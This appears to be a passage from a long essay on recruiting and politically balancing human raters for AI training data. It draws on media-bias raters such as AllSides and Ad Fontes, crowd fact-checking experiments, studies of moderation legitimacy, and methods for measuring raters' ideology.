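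In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in federal court in February, NewsGuard argues that the FTC is punishing it for protected speech. It objects particularly to a 2025 order that let the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic merge on terms that stop the merged company from using NewsGuard's ratings. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson answered that the FTC was investigating whether advertisers had colluded, that many other organizations had received similar demands, and that NewsGuard had not changed its speech in response.

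In April 2026 the FTC settled with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the terms stop them from using such ratings to direct ad money unless the advertiser explicitly asks. The FTC then withdrew its demand for documents. A judge denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it hadn't shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. The appeals court heard arguments in October. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reported that the judges again pressed the company on what harm it had suffered. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

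The litigation is about government power and antitrust law, so it may never settle whether the ratings lean left or right. NewsGuard offers some evidence that they don't. Fox News scores higher than MSNBC (now MS NOW), and the conservative Daily Caller scores higher than the liberal Daily Kos. NewsGuard also points out that Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low rating, sued it for defamation and lost. But NewsGuard chose these examples, and a few pairs of outlets can't rule out a lean across thousands. Complaints from both sides are weak evidence too, because left-leaning sites with low ratings would be annoyed even if the system leaned left.

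A better test would be to draw a random sample of NewsGuard's decisions, hide the original verdicts, and have a politically mixed panel apply the same criteria to the same evidence. If right-leaning panelists overturned many of the failing verdicts on right-leaning sites and left-leaning panelists did not, NewsGuard would know which criteria to tighten. An AI developer could audit its own raters the same way, ideally before anyone accuses it of bias.

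### Discussion or independent scoring

Otero and colleagues give sensible reasons for live panels. Analysts have to justify their scores, they hear other perspectives, and one can point out something the others missed. A right-leaning analyst might notice, for instance, that an article on a police shooting leaves out that the suspect was armed.

The drawback is that the outcome then depends on who persuades whom. Suppose the left, center and right analysts first score an article −4, −6 and −18. If the right-leaning analyst gives way and moves to −10, the average is −6.7. If the other two accept that analyst's point and move to −12 and −13, the average is −14.3. Both outcomes satisfy the eight-point rule. Better arguments could produce either one, but so could seniority, a forceful personality or a wish to avoid sending the article to a second panel.

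Both companies have analysts score privately before discussion, which is a good compromise if the developer keeps the first scores. Those scores show which items the analysts disagreed on and, when compared with the final scores, whether one side yields more often. If one side does, that is a reason to read the analysts' explanations to find out why. Scores given after discussion are no longer independent, so close agreement among them is poor evidence that a panel is reliable.

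I would expect discussion to be most valuable when someone has missed a fact, and least valuable when the analysts simply have different values.

Live calls are also slow. Ad Fontes Media's panels have taken about seven years to rate 94,600 items, whereas the reward data for InstructGPT alone covered 33,000 prompts. Ad Fontes handles larger volumes with a machine-learning model trained on its analysts' scores. AllSides introduced its survey version, without discussion, so that it could review outlets faster and more often. A developer could similarly have raters score everything independently and discuss only the items on which they differ most.

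### Hiding or showing the source

Removing an outlet's name stops raters from judging its reputation instead of its content. The argument for keeping the name is that readers normally see it. Otero told Poynter (2021), a journalism institute, "No one encounters content blind." Branded pages also include photos and layout, which can be slanted too.

AllSides' ratings differ, sometimes by a lot, between blind surveys and panels that can see an outlet's branding. In the blind survey of December 2024, participants placed both the technology magazine WIRED (−0.31) and the conservative Washington Times (0.04) in the center. Panels that could see the branding rated WIRED as Left and the Washington Times as Lean Right (2.57). This comparison can't isolate the effect of branding, because the panels also had training, held discussions and saw different material, and for WIRED they concentrated on its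 political coverage. Results also differ between blind surveys. The Associated Press scored −3.72 in October 2024 and −2.03 in December, perhaps because each survey uses so few articles.

To isolate the effect of the source's name, a developer would have to show the same items to similar raters and hide the source for a random half. For chatbot answers, raters should probably never know which company's model wrote the text, since that has no bearing on its quality. But they need to see an answer's citations to judge its credibility, because an answer that relies on a campaign website is less credible than one that relies on official records. A developer could collect a bias score with the citations hidden, then reveal them and ask about credibility.

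### Political quotas or professional criteria

A quota ensures that someone from each side reviews an item, but not that any of them knows enough to judge it. Three analysts with different politics can all misread the same medical study. Criteria and training address that problem, but they can't show whether people on the other side would apply the criteria the same way.

AllSides also objects to formal criteria because fixed weights distort the overall impression. In its example, an article's neutral photo scores 0 for bias and its sensationalist headline scores 8. The average of 4 suggests moderate bias, though most people would think the headline matters far more. This is a good argument against mechanical averaging, but it doesn't show that raters are better off without a rubric. Ad Fontes Media's analysts avoid the problem by scoring the factors separately and then choosing the overall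 scores themselves.

The two approaches can also be combined. Trained raters of any politics could handle questions with checkable answers. Questions with words like "egregiously misleading" would go to a politically mixed panel, whose members would apply the same written definition and cite the passage that led to their verdict.

### Criticisms of mixed panels

Some critics object that a chart with outlets on both the left and the right creates false balance by implying that the two sides are equally good or bad. Otero and colleagues reply that a simple chart makes complicated data accessible, and that the middle is not necessarily the best position. Their separate reliability scale is a better defense because it allows one side's outlets to score lower than the other's.

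False balance can also arise inside a panel. For example, the left and center analysts might score a fabricated claim of election fraud at 8 and 12 for reliability, while the right-leaning analyst, who believes it, gives it 30. The average would be 16.7, just above the range that Ad Fontes Media classes as misleading or false. The eight-point rule would help by blocking that average and forcing a discussion. But the panel should then settle the question by checking the evidence, because a compromise between the three scores would still be wrong.

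**The center of the scale depends on American politics.** Ad Fontes Media defines its bias categories by the positions of current US elected officials. If a party's positions shift, the same article could receive a different score. The company acknowledges that the spectrum shifts, trains analysts on the changes and is phasing out scores more than five years old. Since March 2025 it has also rated more than 140 foreign outlets against their own countries' politics. However, it requires analyst applicants to live in the United States, and analysts may use translation tools for articles in other languages. A developer with many German users would do better to recruit German raters.

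One objection to Ad Fontes Media's panel is that it draws on too narrow a group of people. Most of its analysts have at least a bachelor's degree, half have completed a graduate degree, and journalists, teachers and librarians are especially common. The company replies that the work requires strong analytical skills and that it also considers other qualities, such as familiarity with US politics. That answer is fair if the aim is accuracy, but weaker if the panel is supposed to represent conservatives or progressives in general, because a conservative librarian with a master's degree may react differently from most conservative voters.

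Few members of the AllSides team have journalism degrees, and an AllSides editor described the team as "a bunch of normies" in *Bias Busters* (2025), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). AllSides concedes that its panels may still lack, for example, a progressive Democrat or a libertarian, and it uses reader feedback to flag ratings that may need another look. Its editor in chief told CJR that the present system is too confined to left and right, and that the company is building a tool to present up to about ten positions on an issue.

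**Conflicts of interest.** CJR reports that AllSides earns most of its revenue from services to clients, including Newsweek and the Associated Press, both of which it rates. There is no evidence that any client has received a favorable rating in return, and in early 2025 AllSides kept the Associated Press at Left even though the latest blind survey supported Lean Left. But AllSides still has an incentive to favor its clients, and an AI developer has a similar incentive when its own staff choose the raters who will decide whether its model is biased.

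### Agreement between rating organizations

If organizations with different raters and methods reach similar results, a developer can worry less about which of them to imitate. In 2023, Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings of news websites' reliability and found that they generally correlated highly, meaning the experts ranked sites in a similar order. The experts could still draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable sites in different places, or share the same blind spots.

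Researchers often treat sites that score below 60 on NewsGuard's scale as untrustworthy. *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* audited the ratings from 2019 to 2024 and found them reasonably stable since 2022. It also warned that this cut-off can distort results, because a few very popular sites, such as Breitbart and the German tabloid Bild, score close to it.

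There is less evidence on political bias. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) found that AllSides' ratings were broadly consistent with ChatGPT's scores for the slant of news articles. ChatGPT may have learned the outlets' reputations, or even AllSides' ratings, from its training data, so the two measures are probably less independent than they look.

Comparisons are also difficult because the organizations measure different things. *NELA-GT-2018* (2019), a dataset for misinformation research, gathers labels from eight sources, including NewsGuard, which rates reliability, and AllSides, which rates slant. Even two bias ratings may not be comparable. Ad Fontes Media includes opinion pieces in its score for the New York Times, whereas AllSides often rates a newspaper's opinion section separately. The two companies could therefore give the paper different scores even if they agreed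 about every article in it.

These details matter because research on bias and misinformation relies heavily on AllSides, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check, according to *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024). Developers who use such ratings as training labels should repeat the analysis with another organization's ratings and a different cut-off. They should also be wary of giving every article its outlet's label, because AllSides' reviewers found that bias varied from one Bulwark article to the next. A model trained on outlet labels might also learn to recognize The Bulwark's style instead of political slant.

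## Untrained members of the public as raters

A trained panel takes a long time to build. A developer could instead collect quick judgments from many untrained people and average them, a method often called the wisdom of crowds. In the classic example, visitors to a country fair guessed the weight of an ox, and their average was off by only a pound although nobody guessed correctly. Averaging cancels individual errors but not shared ones. An ox gains nothing by hiding its weight, as Sanderson and Tucker (2021) point out in *A Modest Ox*, but people who write false news are trying to get many readers to make the same error.

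Most experiments with crowds concern credibility, because researchers can compare the crowd's judgments with those of professional fact-checkers. There is no comparable benchmark for harm, so some researchers have asked instead whose decisions the public would accept.

### An experiment with headlines

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on the kind of articles a platform has to check. Facebook supplied 796 links picked by its algorithms, which favored articles that were widely shared, likely to be misleading, or about civic or health topics. The researchers removed dead links and articles with no factual claim in the headline or opening lines, then randomly selected 207 of the rest.

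In February 2020, 1,128 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each rated 20 of these articles. Half of them saw only the headline and opening lines, and the other half also saw the publisher's web domain. Each rating took about 36 seconds. Three professional fact-checkers rated all 207 articles after researching them online.

The fact-checkers often disagreed with one another. The average correlation between their accuracy scores was 0.62, or 0.56 on political articles, and all three chose the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for only about half of the articles. Allen and colleagues used 0.62 as the standard for the crowd. The average rating from eight raters, who were balanced between the parties and saw the publisher, correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. For 12 raters who didn't see the publisher, the correlation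 was 0.57. Neither figure is significantly below 0.62. At 15 cents a minute, ten raters cost about $0.90 per article.

This comparison flatters the crowd. The researchers scored the crowd against the average of three fact-checkers, but scored each fact-checker against one colleague at a time. An average is easier to match, because some of the individual fact-checkers' quirks have canceled out. If the three are equally variable and every pair has the same correlation r, switching from one fact-checker to the average of three raises the crowd's correlation by a factor of

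√(3 / (1 + 2r))

With r = 0.62, the factor is about 1.16, so the crowd's 0.58 corresponds to roughly 0.50 against a single fact-checker. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) points out this mismatch and reports that, in a like-for-like comparison, even fifty of Allen and colleagues' raters did slightly worse than one fact-checker. That is impressive for people who spent half a minute on a headline, but it doesn't show that ten of them can replace a professional.

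In 86% of comparisons between an article that most fact-checkers called true and one that they didn't, a crowd of 26 raters who saw the publisher scored the true one higher. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, and below 80% for the others.

Allen and colleagues couldn't audit how Facebook chose the articles, and they acknowledge that the company might have sent easy ones. But crowds did substantially better on an older set of headlines picked by researchers, so Facebook's articles were at least harder than the material academics usually use.

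### Why an all-Democrat crowd did no better

Workers who preferred the Democratic Party agreed with the fact-checkers significantly more than those who preferred the Republican Party. However, an all-Democrat crowd of 26 did not significantly outperform a balanced crowd of 26, either on the correlation (p = 0.35) or at telling true articles from the rest (p = 0.18), so the study doesn't show that a developer would get better credibility judgments by hiring only Democrats.

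Resnick and colleagues describe a rating as the sum of three parts, which helps to explain this result:

rating = truth + error shared by the rater's group + individual noise

Averaging 26 people's ratings removes most of the noise, whatever their politics. As Allen and colleagues emphasize, less accurate raters therefore do little damage in a large crowd.

Mixing the sides can also shrink the shared error. Suppose an article deserves a 4 on a seven-point accuracy scale, and Democrats give it 3.4 on average while Republicans give it 5. The Democrats are off by 0.6 and the Republicans by 1, but a balanced crowd averages 4.2 and is off by only 0.2, because the two groups err in opposite directions. If the Republicans had averaged 3 instead, adding them to the Democrats would have raised the error to 0.8. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods*, which summarizes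 a 2024 review of crowd research, says that partisan biases in flagging are symmetrical enough to essentially cancel out. A developer should check whether this holds for its own topics.

The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two crowds are equally good. Composition also matters more when the crowd is small. Using only Democrats, or only people with high political knowledge, roughly halved the number of raters that Allen and colleagues needed to reach the fact-checkers' benchmark. Selecting for knowledge seems the better way to save money, since a developer can do it within each party and keep the parties balanced.

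### Fact-checkers as a disputed yardstick

In all of these results, accuracy means agreement with fact-checkers, but Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans and half of Americans overall considered fact-checkers biased. If fact-checkers do lean left, Democrats would agree with them more often than Republicans would, even if both groups were equally good at recognizing falsehoods.

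Resnick and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared raters with journalists. After searching for evidence, seven liberals were enough to match a panel of three journalists, while 18 conservatives couldn't match a panel of two. The researchers say their data can't show whether the liberals knew more or shared a bias with the journalists. In Allen and colleagues' study, the party gap also appeared on nonpolitical articles, which suggests that ideology may not be the whole explanation. Neither sample was representative of the two parties.

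A developer that keeps only raters who agree with fact-checkers on a set of test items will probably reject more conservatives than liberals, and it won't know whether it has removed poor judgment or a different point of view. Test items that a primary document settles, such as a roll-call vote or a court filing, avoid most of this problem. Allen and colleagues declined to pay their raters for matching the fact-checkers, because that would have opened the crowd to the same complaints of bias that fact-checkers face.

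### Worse results on fresh stories

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, reached a less favorable conclusion. On each of 39 days, they took the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality news sites: left-leaning, right-leaning and neither. About 90 American adults and a group of professional fact-checkers judged each article within 72 hours of its publication. This produced 12,883 lay judgments of 135 articles.

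The researchers counted how often the crowd's most common verdict matched the fact-checkers'. Random and ideologically balanced crowds both matched less than 63% of the time, compared with 72.8% for a single fact-checker. Crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining the judgments reached 68%, compared with a benchmark of 69.4% for the articles in question. With only 135 articles, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so the size of the gap between crowds and fact-checkers is uncertain.

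Sanderson and Tucker, who both worked on the study, list three ways it differed from Allen and colleagues' experiment. The study's articles all came from low-quality sites, its raters read whole articles instead of headlines, and the stories were new. Many of Allen and colleagues' articles were months or years old, so other outlets had often established the facts by then.

Resnick and colleagues reused articles from both studies, so their results help narrow down the cause. Their raters also read whole articles, yet they did well. On 98 of the articles from low-quality sites, rated weeks or months after publication, 19 or more lay raters outperformed three journalists. Timing therefore seems the most likely cause, though Resnick and colleagues also screened their raters more carefully. A direct test would have similar people judge the same stories on the first day and again months later.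 Until then, developers should be wary of using crowds to rate chatbot answers about breaking news.

### Asking raters to search for evidence

Resnick and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether raters do better after looking something up. They collected ratings for each of 368 articles from 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives under each of three procedures. Some workers only read the article. Others also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found. A third group did not search but reviewed up to four of those links, including the ones most popular with liberals and with conservatives.

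The researchers scored each panel by how well its average rating predicted the rating of a journalist outside the panel.

| | Read the article only | Searched for evidence | Reviewed others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal–conservative correlation, all articles | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Liberal–conservative correlation, political articles from Facebook's set | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Lay raters needed to match one journalist | 8 | 4 | 4 |
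| Lay raters needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 16 | More than 54 |

Both kinds of evidence reduced disagreement between the sides, most clearly on political articles. This supports the earlier advice to give raters a source before concluding that a factual disagreement is political.

Raters agreed most when they reviewed shared links, but large panels were more accurate when raters searched independently. Resnick and colleagues suspect that people who saw the same few links made the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove. They suggest combining the two methods. A developer could have raters search first and then review links that people on the other political side found.

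These results have some limits. Only 28% of workers assigned to the search procedure passed the entry test, compared with 41% of those who just read the article, so the searchers may have been more diligent to begin with. On the political articles from Facebook's set, even 54 raters failed to match three journalists. Resnick and colleagues collected the ratings in 2020, before workers could paste an article into a capable chatbot. If many raters now ask the same chatbot, their errors will no longer be independent, and 16 ratings may be little more informative than one.

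Searching costs more too. Resnick and colleagues paid $1 per rating, so matching one journalist cost $4 per article and matching three cost $16.

### Specialist topics and other countries

Crowds can struggle with specialist material. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022) describes an experiment by Bhuiyan and colleagues in which lay workers, journalists and scientists rated 50 climate articles. Ratings from panels of up to 25 lay workers matched those of three scientists less closely than three journalists' ratings did. Lay raters are likely to have similar trouble with answers about drug trials or tax law.

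The main experiments all used American raters. The broadest international evidence comes from a 2023 study by Antonio Arechar and colleagues, in which more than 34,000 people in 16 countries judged headlines about COVID-19. In every country, their average ratings separated true headlines from false ones with high accuracy. But the researchers had selected headlines that were clearly true or false, which are easier for crowds to judge than the articles Facebook supplied.

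Political balance may also be harder to achieve outside the United States. Allen and colleagues note that America's two parties are about equal in size, so neither dominates a crowd's average. Where one ethnic or religious group greatly outnumbers another, falsehoods about the minority could come out as true in a simple average of ratings. A developer in such a country would need to give the minority's ratings extra weight or report them separately.

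### Whose decisions people accept

When people disagree about whether a post is hateful, research will not settle the question for everyone. A developer may then care about *perceived legitimacy*, meaning whether people accept someone's right to decide.

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues showed 93 US Facebook users contentious posts involving hate speech, incitement to violence or misinformation. Each participant saw four decisions to remove a post or leave it up, one each attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. The researchers chose the outcomes at random.

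The researchers expected juries to do best, but participants preferred experts. On a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points, expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 higher than algorithms, but not significantly higher than contractors. In written comments, 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views. Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered much more than who made it, changing the score by up to 7.4 points. A developer therefore can't expect a well-chosen panel to satisfy people who disagree with its decisions.

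Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger survey, with 3,000 Americans, for *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*. They asked who should decide whether online content is "harmfully misleading", and told participants to suppose they disagreed with the decision. This is a good design because people rarely question a process when they like its outcome.

| Who decides | Legitimacy (1 to 7) |
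|---|---|
| Three experts in the subject | 4.17 |
| Three professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Three journalists | 3.72 |
| Three laypeople, politically balanced | 3.61 |
| Three laypeople from a nationally representative pool | 3.45 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.15 |
| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| The head of the company | 2.79 |
| A coin flip | 2.78 |

These scores are for juries whose members don't discuss the content and, if they are laypeople, need no qualifications. Lay juries gained legitimacy when they had 30 members, when members had to pass a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and when they discussed the content. A jury of 3,000 did no better than one of 30. With all three features, a politically balanced jury scored 4.15 and a representative one 4.21, about the same as the subject experts.

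Republicans rated expert panels lower than Democrats did and preferred the best lay juries to the best expert panels, while Democrats preferred the experts. But even Republicans rated experts above a small, unqualified lay jury, so their preference for lay juries depended on the jury's size and qualifications. Neither survey covered chatbots, and people may have different views about who should shape an AI model's answers. Still, the low score for the head of the company should concern developers who plan to have their own executives settle contested questions.

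### Assigned raters and volunteers

The crowds in the fact-checking experiments rated whatever the researchers gave them. Volunteers choose their own items, and their politics can influence the choice.

In *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024) studied Birdwatch, the Twitter program that later became Community Notes. Members could flag any tweet as misleading and write a note explaining why. Between January and June 2021, 74% of the 4,025 members wrote no notes. Members with more extreme politics flagged more tweets, and a larger share of their flags were on tweets favorable to the other side.

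However, their flags were not detectably less accurate. The researchers hired two fact-checkers to judge 461 of the flagged tweets, and 79% of the notes matched the fact-checkers' verdicts. (An earlier figure from MIT Sloan, 86% of 57 tweets, required only that at least one fact-checker agreed.) About two-thirds of the flags were on misleading tweets that favored the other side, and only 12% were on misleading tweets that favored the flagger's own side. Partisans seem fairly good at finding their opponents' falsehoods but much less interested in finding their own side's.

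In a survey experiment by the same researchers, 2,380 people could flag any of 80 headlines. The more politically motivated half submitted about twice as many flags as the other half, and 77% of their flags were on false headlines, compared with 62% for the other half. Excluding strong partisans would therefore have removed most of the flags and lowered the share that were on false headlines.

Volunteers can flag false claims accurately and still produce a politically lopsided dataset. Suppose 70 left-leaning and 30 right-leaning volunteers each flag one false claim made by the other side. Every flag is correct, but 70% are on claims from the right, even if both sides made the same number of false claims. A model trained on these flags could learn that right-wing claims are more often false. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on chatbots raise the same concern, because users choose which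 answers to rate.

Volunteers can also coordinate to bury accurate content they dislike. Community Notes tries to limit this by requiring approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Assigning items at random is a simpler protection, and it is easy for a developer that pays its raters. Volunteer reports are still useful for finding problems if assigned raters from both sides then make the judgments used for training.

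### Trained panels and crowds compared

| | Small trained panel | Large untrained crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Recruitment, about 20 to 35 hours of training per person, and time for discussion | In 2020, about $0.90 per article for ten quick ratings, or $16 for 16 ratings with searches |
| Speed | Ad Fontes Media: 94,600 items in about seven years | Allen and colleagues: more than 22,000 individual ratings in three days |
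| Skill | Can learn long guidelines and explain scores | Good on clear cases, weaker on new stories and specialist topics |
| Acceptance | Training and discussion probably help, but small size hurts | Can rival experts if members are qualified, numerous and allowed to discuss |

The crowd's cost advantage depends on the task. Quick ratings of 10,000 headlines would cost about $9,000 at Allen and colleagues' rates, while having 16 people research each of 10,000 articles would cost $160,000 at Resnick and colleagues' rates. Chatbot answers are usually longer than headlines, so rating 10,000 of them would cost more than $9,000. The results also depend on collecting several ratings per item. Ratings from a single lay rater who only read the article had a correlation of 0.46 with a journalist's, and many preference datasets have only one label per comparison.

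The public trusts juries more when their members talk to each other, but averaging the members' judgments is most accurate when they judge independently. Having members score privately before they discuss, as Ad Fontes Media and AllSides do, is a reasonable compromise here too.

Long service may also make raters more likely to believe false claims. People tend to find a claim more believable after seeing it repeatedly, and a permanent panel may see the same falsehoods every week. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* suggests an easy remedy in its title: reminding moderators to think about accuracy. Spreading the items across a large crowd also reduces each person's exposure.

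A developer with many items and a limited budget should probably have a balanced crowd rate everything and a trained panel review a selection. Facebook's Community Review program similarly used paid lay raters to choose which content its professional fact-checkers should see first. The trained panel should review the items on which the crowd's two sides differ most, plus a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, the developer would miss cases where left and right make the same mistake.

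## Choosing the political sides and finding out where raters stand

To balance a panel, or to see where its sides differ, a developer has to decide what the sides are and work out which raters belong to each. Both steps are hard because many Americans who call themselves conservative hold some liberal views, and people who want paid work sometimes claim to be whatever the employer is looking for.

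### Equal thirds

AllSides and Ad Fontes Media both split their panels equally between left, center and right. The main appeal of this split is simplicity, since one panel covers every topic, the developer can explain it in a sentence, and nobody has to revise it when the polls change. An equal split also includes people who identify with neither side. About one in three Americans call themselves moderate, as Fowler, Hill and colleagues note in *Moderates* (2023).

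Equal weight can also be defended on principle. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Rawls's proposal that people should choose rules as if they didn't know what position in society they would occupy. Someone who might turn out to be on either side would want the sides treated alike. Stray and colleagues apply this to the two sides of a particular issue, but the argument also works for left and right. They acknowledge the objection that formal equality can preserve an unjust status quo. They reply that equal weight already favors the smaller side, and that people often disagree about which side holds the power.

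Reserving a third of the raters for the center is harder to justify. If the developer wants answers that opposing sides will accept, center raters take a third of the budget without showing what either side thinks. They are more useful for learning how an answer strikes people with no strong political loyalties, who make up a large part of most chatbots' audience.

### Shares that match the population

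A big advantage of proportional panels is that every member of the public counts the same. Suppose 20% of a country is on one side of an issue and 80% is on the other. Giving each side half the weight makes each person in the minority count four times as much as a person in the majority. That weighting is hard to defend if the developer claims its model reflects public opinion.

A proportional panel can have too few raters from small sides to measure their views reliably. A panel of 30 would include only three raters from a side with 10% of the population, and one rater with unusual views could change that side's result.

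The developer can recruit raters from each side in one proportion and weight their labels in another. Suppose it hires 15 left-leaning and 15 right-leaning raters in a country that is 60% left-leaning, and 80% of the left-leaning raters and 40% of the right-leaning raters approve of an answer. Approval is 60% if the two sides are weighted equally and 64% if they are weighted by their share of the population. The developer can calculate both figures from the same labels, and it has enough raters on each side to measure each side's approval separately.

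### Sides defined issue by issue

A rater's overall politics can be a poor guide to their view on a particular topic. A conservative who opposes the death penalty probably reads an answer about executions differently from most other conservatives. The strongest argument for issue-specific sides is that they group raters by the disagreement that matters for the item.

Stray and colleagues' dataset, PARETO, shows how often this could make a difference. The researchers asked 7,434 US participants for their positions on four issues each, drawn from a list of 20, before they rated chatbot answers. The researchers analyzed the positions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which people's positions vary most. The main direction ran from liberal to conservative, but another accounted for almost as much variation. Views on labor unions and the death penalty were closer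 to this other direction than to the left–right one. Most participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative positions.

The mixture is weaker evidence than it looks. A consistent centrist would also give some liberal and some conservative answers, depending on how far each proposal went. The analysis also had only four positions per person, which left 80% of the table empty and could exaggerate the importance of the other direction. When Stray and colleagues coded every position as liberal or conservative, all the correlations between issues were positive.

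Other evidence suggests that left and right are a reasonable default. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, compared groups' most common answers to 1,065 Pew survey questions. Democrats and Republicans differed on 939 of them, while men and women differed on 450. Two groups can have different most common answers even if their percentages are close. Fowler and colleagues analyzed surveys of more than 280,000 Americans and estimated that a single left–right dimension described the views of 73% well, but not those of the rest.

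A developer could hire a pool balanced between left and right, record the raters' positions on common topics, and regroup them for each item by their position on its topic. Suppose 64 of 100 raters favor the death penalty and 36 oppose it. If 80% of supporters and 30% of opponents approve of an answer, the pool's overall approval is 62%. Weighting the two sides equally gives 55%.

The difficulty with issue-specific sides is choosing the question that defines them. Stray and colleagues looked through hundreds of survey questions to find one for each issue. For guns, they asked whether the government should "impose stricter gun control measures or protect broad Second Amendment rights", which is hard to answer for people who want both. For abortion, they grouped people who answered "legal in all cases" with those who answered "legal in most cases", although the two may disagree about a model's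 answer on late-term abortion. Many prompts also involve several issues at once, or an issue that the developer never asked about. Issue-specific sides are probably worth the trouble for a few topics that come up often, with left and right used for everything else.

### Who counts as center

A "center" rater could be someone with moderate views, someone with strong views that don't fit either party, or someone who wasn't paying attention to the questions. Fowler and colleagues built a statistical model to distinguish these groups. They estimated that 21% of Americans have genuine views that a left–right scale describes poorly, and that 6.5% answer policy questions more or less at random.

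The people with unusual combinations of views are particularly important for a panel. In surveys from 2016 to 2018, 85% of them wanted to ban late-term abortion, almost as high a share as among conservatives, but only 19% opposed raising the minimum wage. Averaging these positions makes them look moderate. Fowler and colleagues estimated that just under half of Americans whose average was close to the middle belonged to this group.

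A panel split equally among left, center and right can therefore lean left on one topic and right on another. Suppose four of the ten center raters on a panel of 30 are economically left-wing and socially conservative. The panel then has 14 people on the left and ten on the right for an answer about the minimum wage, and the reverse for an answer about abortion. The developer can ask center raters about specific issues and count them on the side they take on each.

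### Several parties and small minorities

In a country with many parties, giving each party equal weight would be a mistake. If the left has four parties and the right has two, the left gets two-thirds of the panel even if both camps have the same number of voters. A party could also double its supporters' influence by splitting in two. Weighting parties by their share of the vote avoids both problems. Another option is to define sides by issue, since even a country with ten parties may have only two or three common positions on nuclear power.

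The developer also needs a rule for which positions deserve a place. If 97% of people agree on a question, giving both sides equal weight would give half the panel to the other 3%. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that groups people by their opinions and guarantees representation to any like-minded group above 1/*k* of the population, where *k* is the number of sides the developer allows. With five sides, a position needs about 20% support to be sure of a place. Guaranteeing a place to a position with 8% support would take 13 sides.

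This rule depends on how many people hold a view, so the developer doesn't have to decide which opinions are respectable. But it can exclude a small group with a direct stake in the answer, such as Muslims in a country where they are 3% of the population. The developer could still recruit enough raters from such a group to report their ratings separately. Stray and colleagues also accept that some positions, such as incitement to imminent violence, shouldn't be represented however many people hold them.

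### Factual questions

Balancing raters helps little with purely factual questions, and Stray and colleagues avoided them. For example, they asked whether people favor carbon taxes rather than whether the climate is changing.

Stray and colleagues hope that balanced approval would still push a model toward accuracy, because each side would object to the other's misleading arguments. They describe this as a question for future research. It may work for some falsehoods, but neither side will object to a misconception that both hold. Stray and colleagues are right, though, that most political controversies mix facts and values, which is another reason to separate the two before rating begins.

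### What people mean by "liberal" and "conservative"

The quickest way to learn a rater's politics is to ask them to place themselves on a scale from "extremely liberal" to "extremely conservative". Yeung and Quek (2024), in *Self-reported political ideology*, surveyed 3,828 people to test what Americans mean by these words. They asked many of them whether each of four beliefs, such as "A powerful government is a threat to citizens' freedom", was liberal, conservative or neither. Only 36% matched a standard textbook's answers on at least three of the four. Self-described moderates did worst, averaging 1.3 correct answers out of four.

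Yeung and Quek also randomly varied the self-placement question. One group saw the usual wording. Another saw the same wording with definitions added, and a third saw the definitions without the words "liberal" and "conservative".

| Question | Correlation between ideology and party |
|---|---|
| Usual wording | 0.58 |
| With definitions | 0.56 |
| With definitions but no labels | 0.26 |

Without the labels, the share of Republicans on the conservative half of the scale fell from 71% to 49%, and the share of Democrats on the liberal half fell from 53% to 40%. Yeung and Quek conclude that the labels partly measure loyalty to a political side. So a developer that wants its panel to match the public's share of conservatives would get a different target depending on whether its question used the labels.

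The experiment probably overstates the problem. The definition of conservatism combined support for traditional values with opposition to government intervention, so someone who wants the government to enforce traditional values had no good place on the scale. The labels may have helped such people understand what the question meant. The textbook's definitions are also open to dispute.

Political scientists disagree about how much ideology the public has. Kinder and Kalmoe, in *Neither Liberal nor Conservative*, argue that most Americans are "innocent of ideology", a view that goes back to the 1960s. This seems to conflict with Fowler and colleagues' finding that one dimension describes most people's policy views, but people can hold views that fit a pattern without knowing the names for it. A low score on a test of political vocabulary therefore doesn't mean that someone's opinions are random.

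For a developer, it isn't necessarily a flaw if the measure picks up party loyalty. When raters decide whether an answer favors the Democrats, their attachment to a party may matter more than their views on taxes, though those views are likely to matter more when the answer is about taxes.

### Party, issue questions, colleagues and past ratings

Asking about party is as quick as asking about ideology, and more people understand the question. But about a third of Americans say they are independent or support another party, though many of them lean toward Democrats or Republicans when pressed. Pew Research Center's *The Political Gap in Americans' News Sources* combines the two questions in an eight-point index that runs from very liberal Democrats to very conservative Republicans and includes independents who lean toward a party. A conservative Democrat scores 4 and a liberal Republican scores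 5. The index works well for a first screening because it takes two questions and separates loyal partisans from people whose party and ideology don't match.

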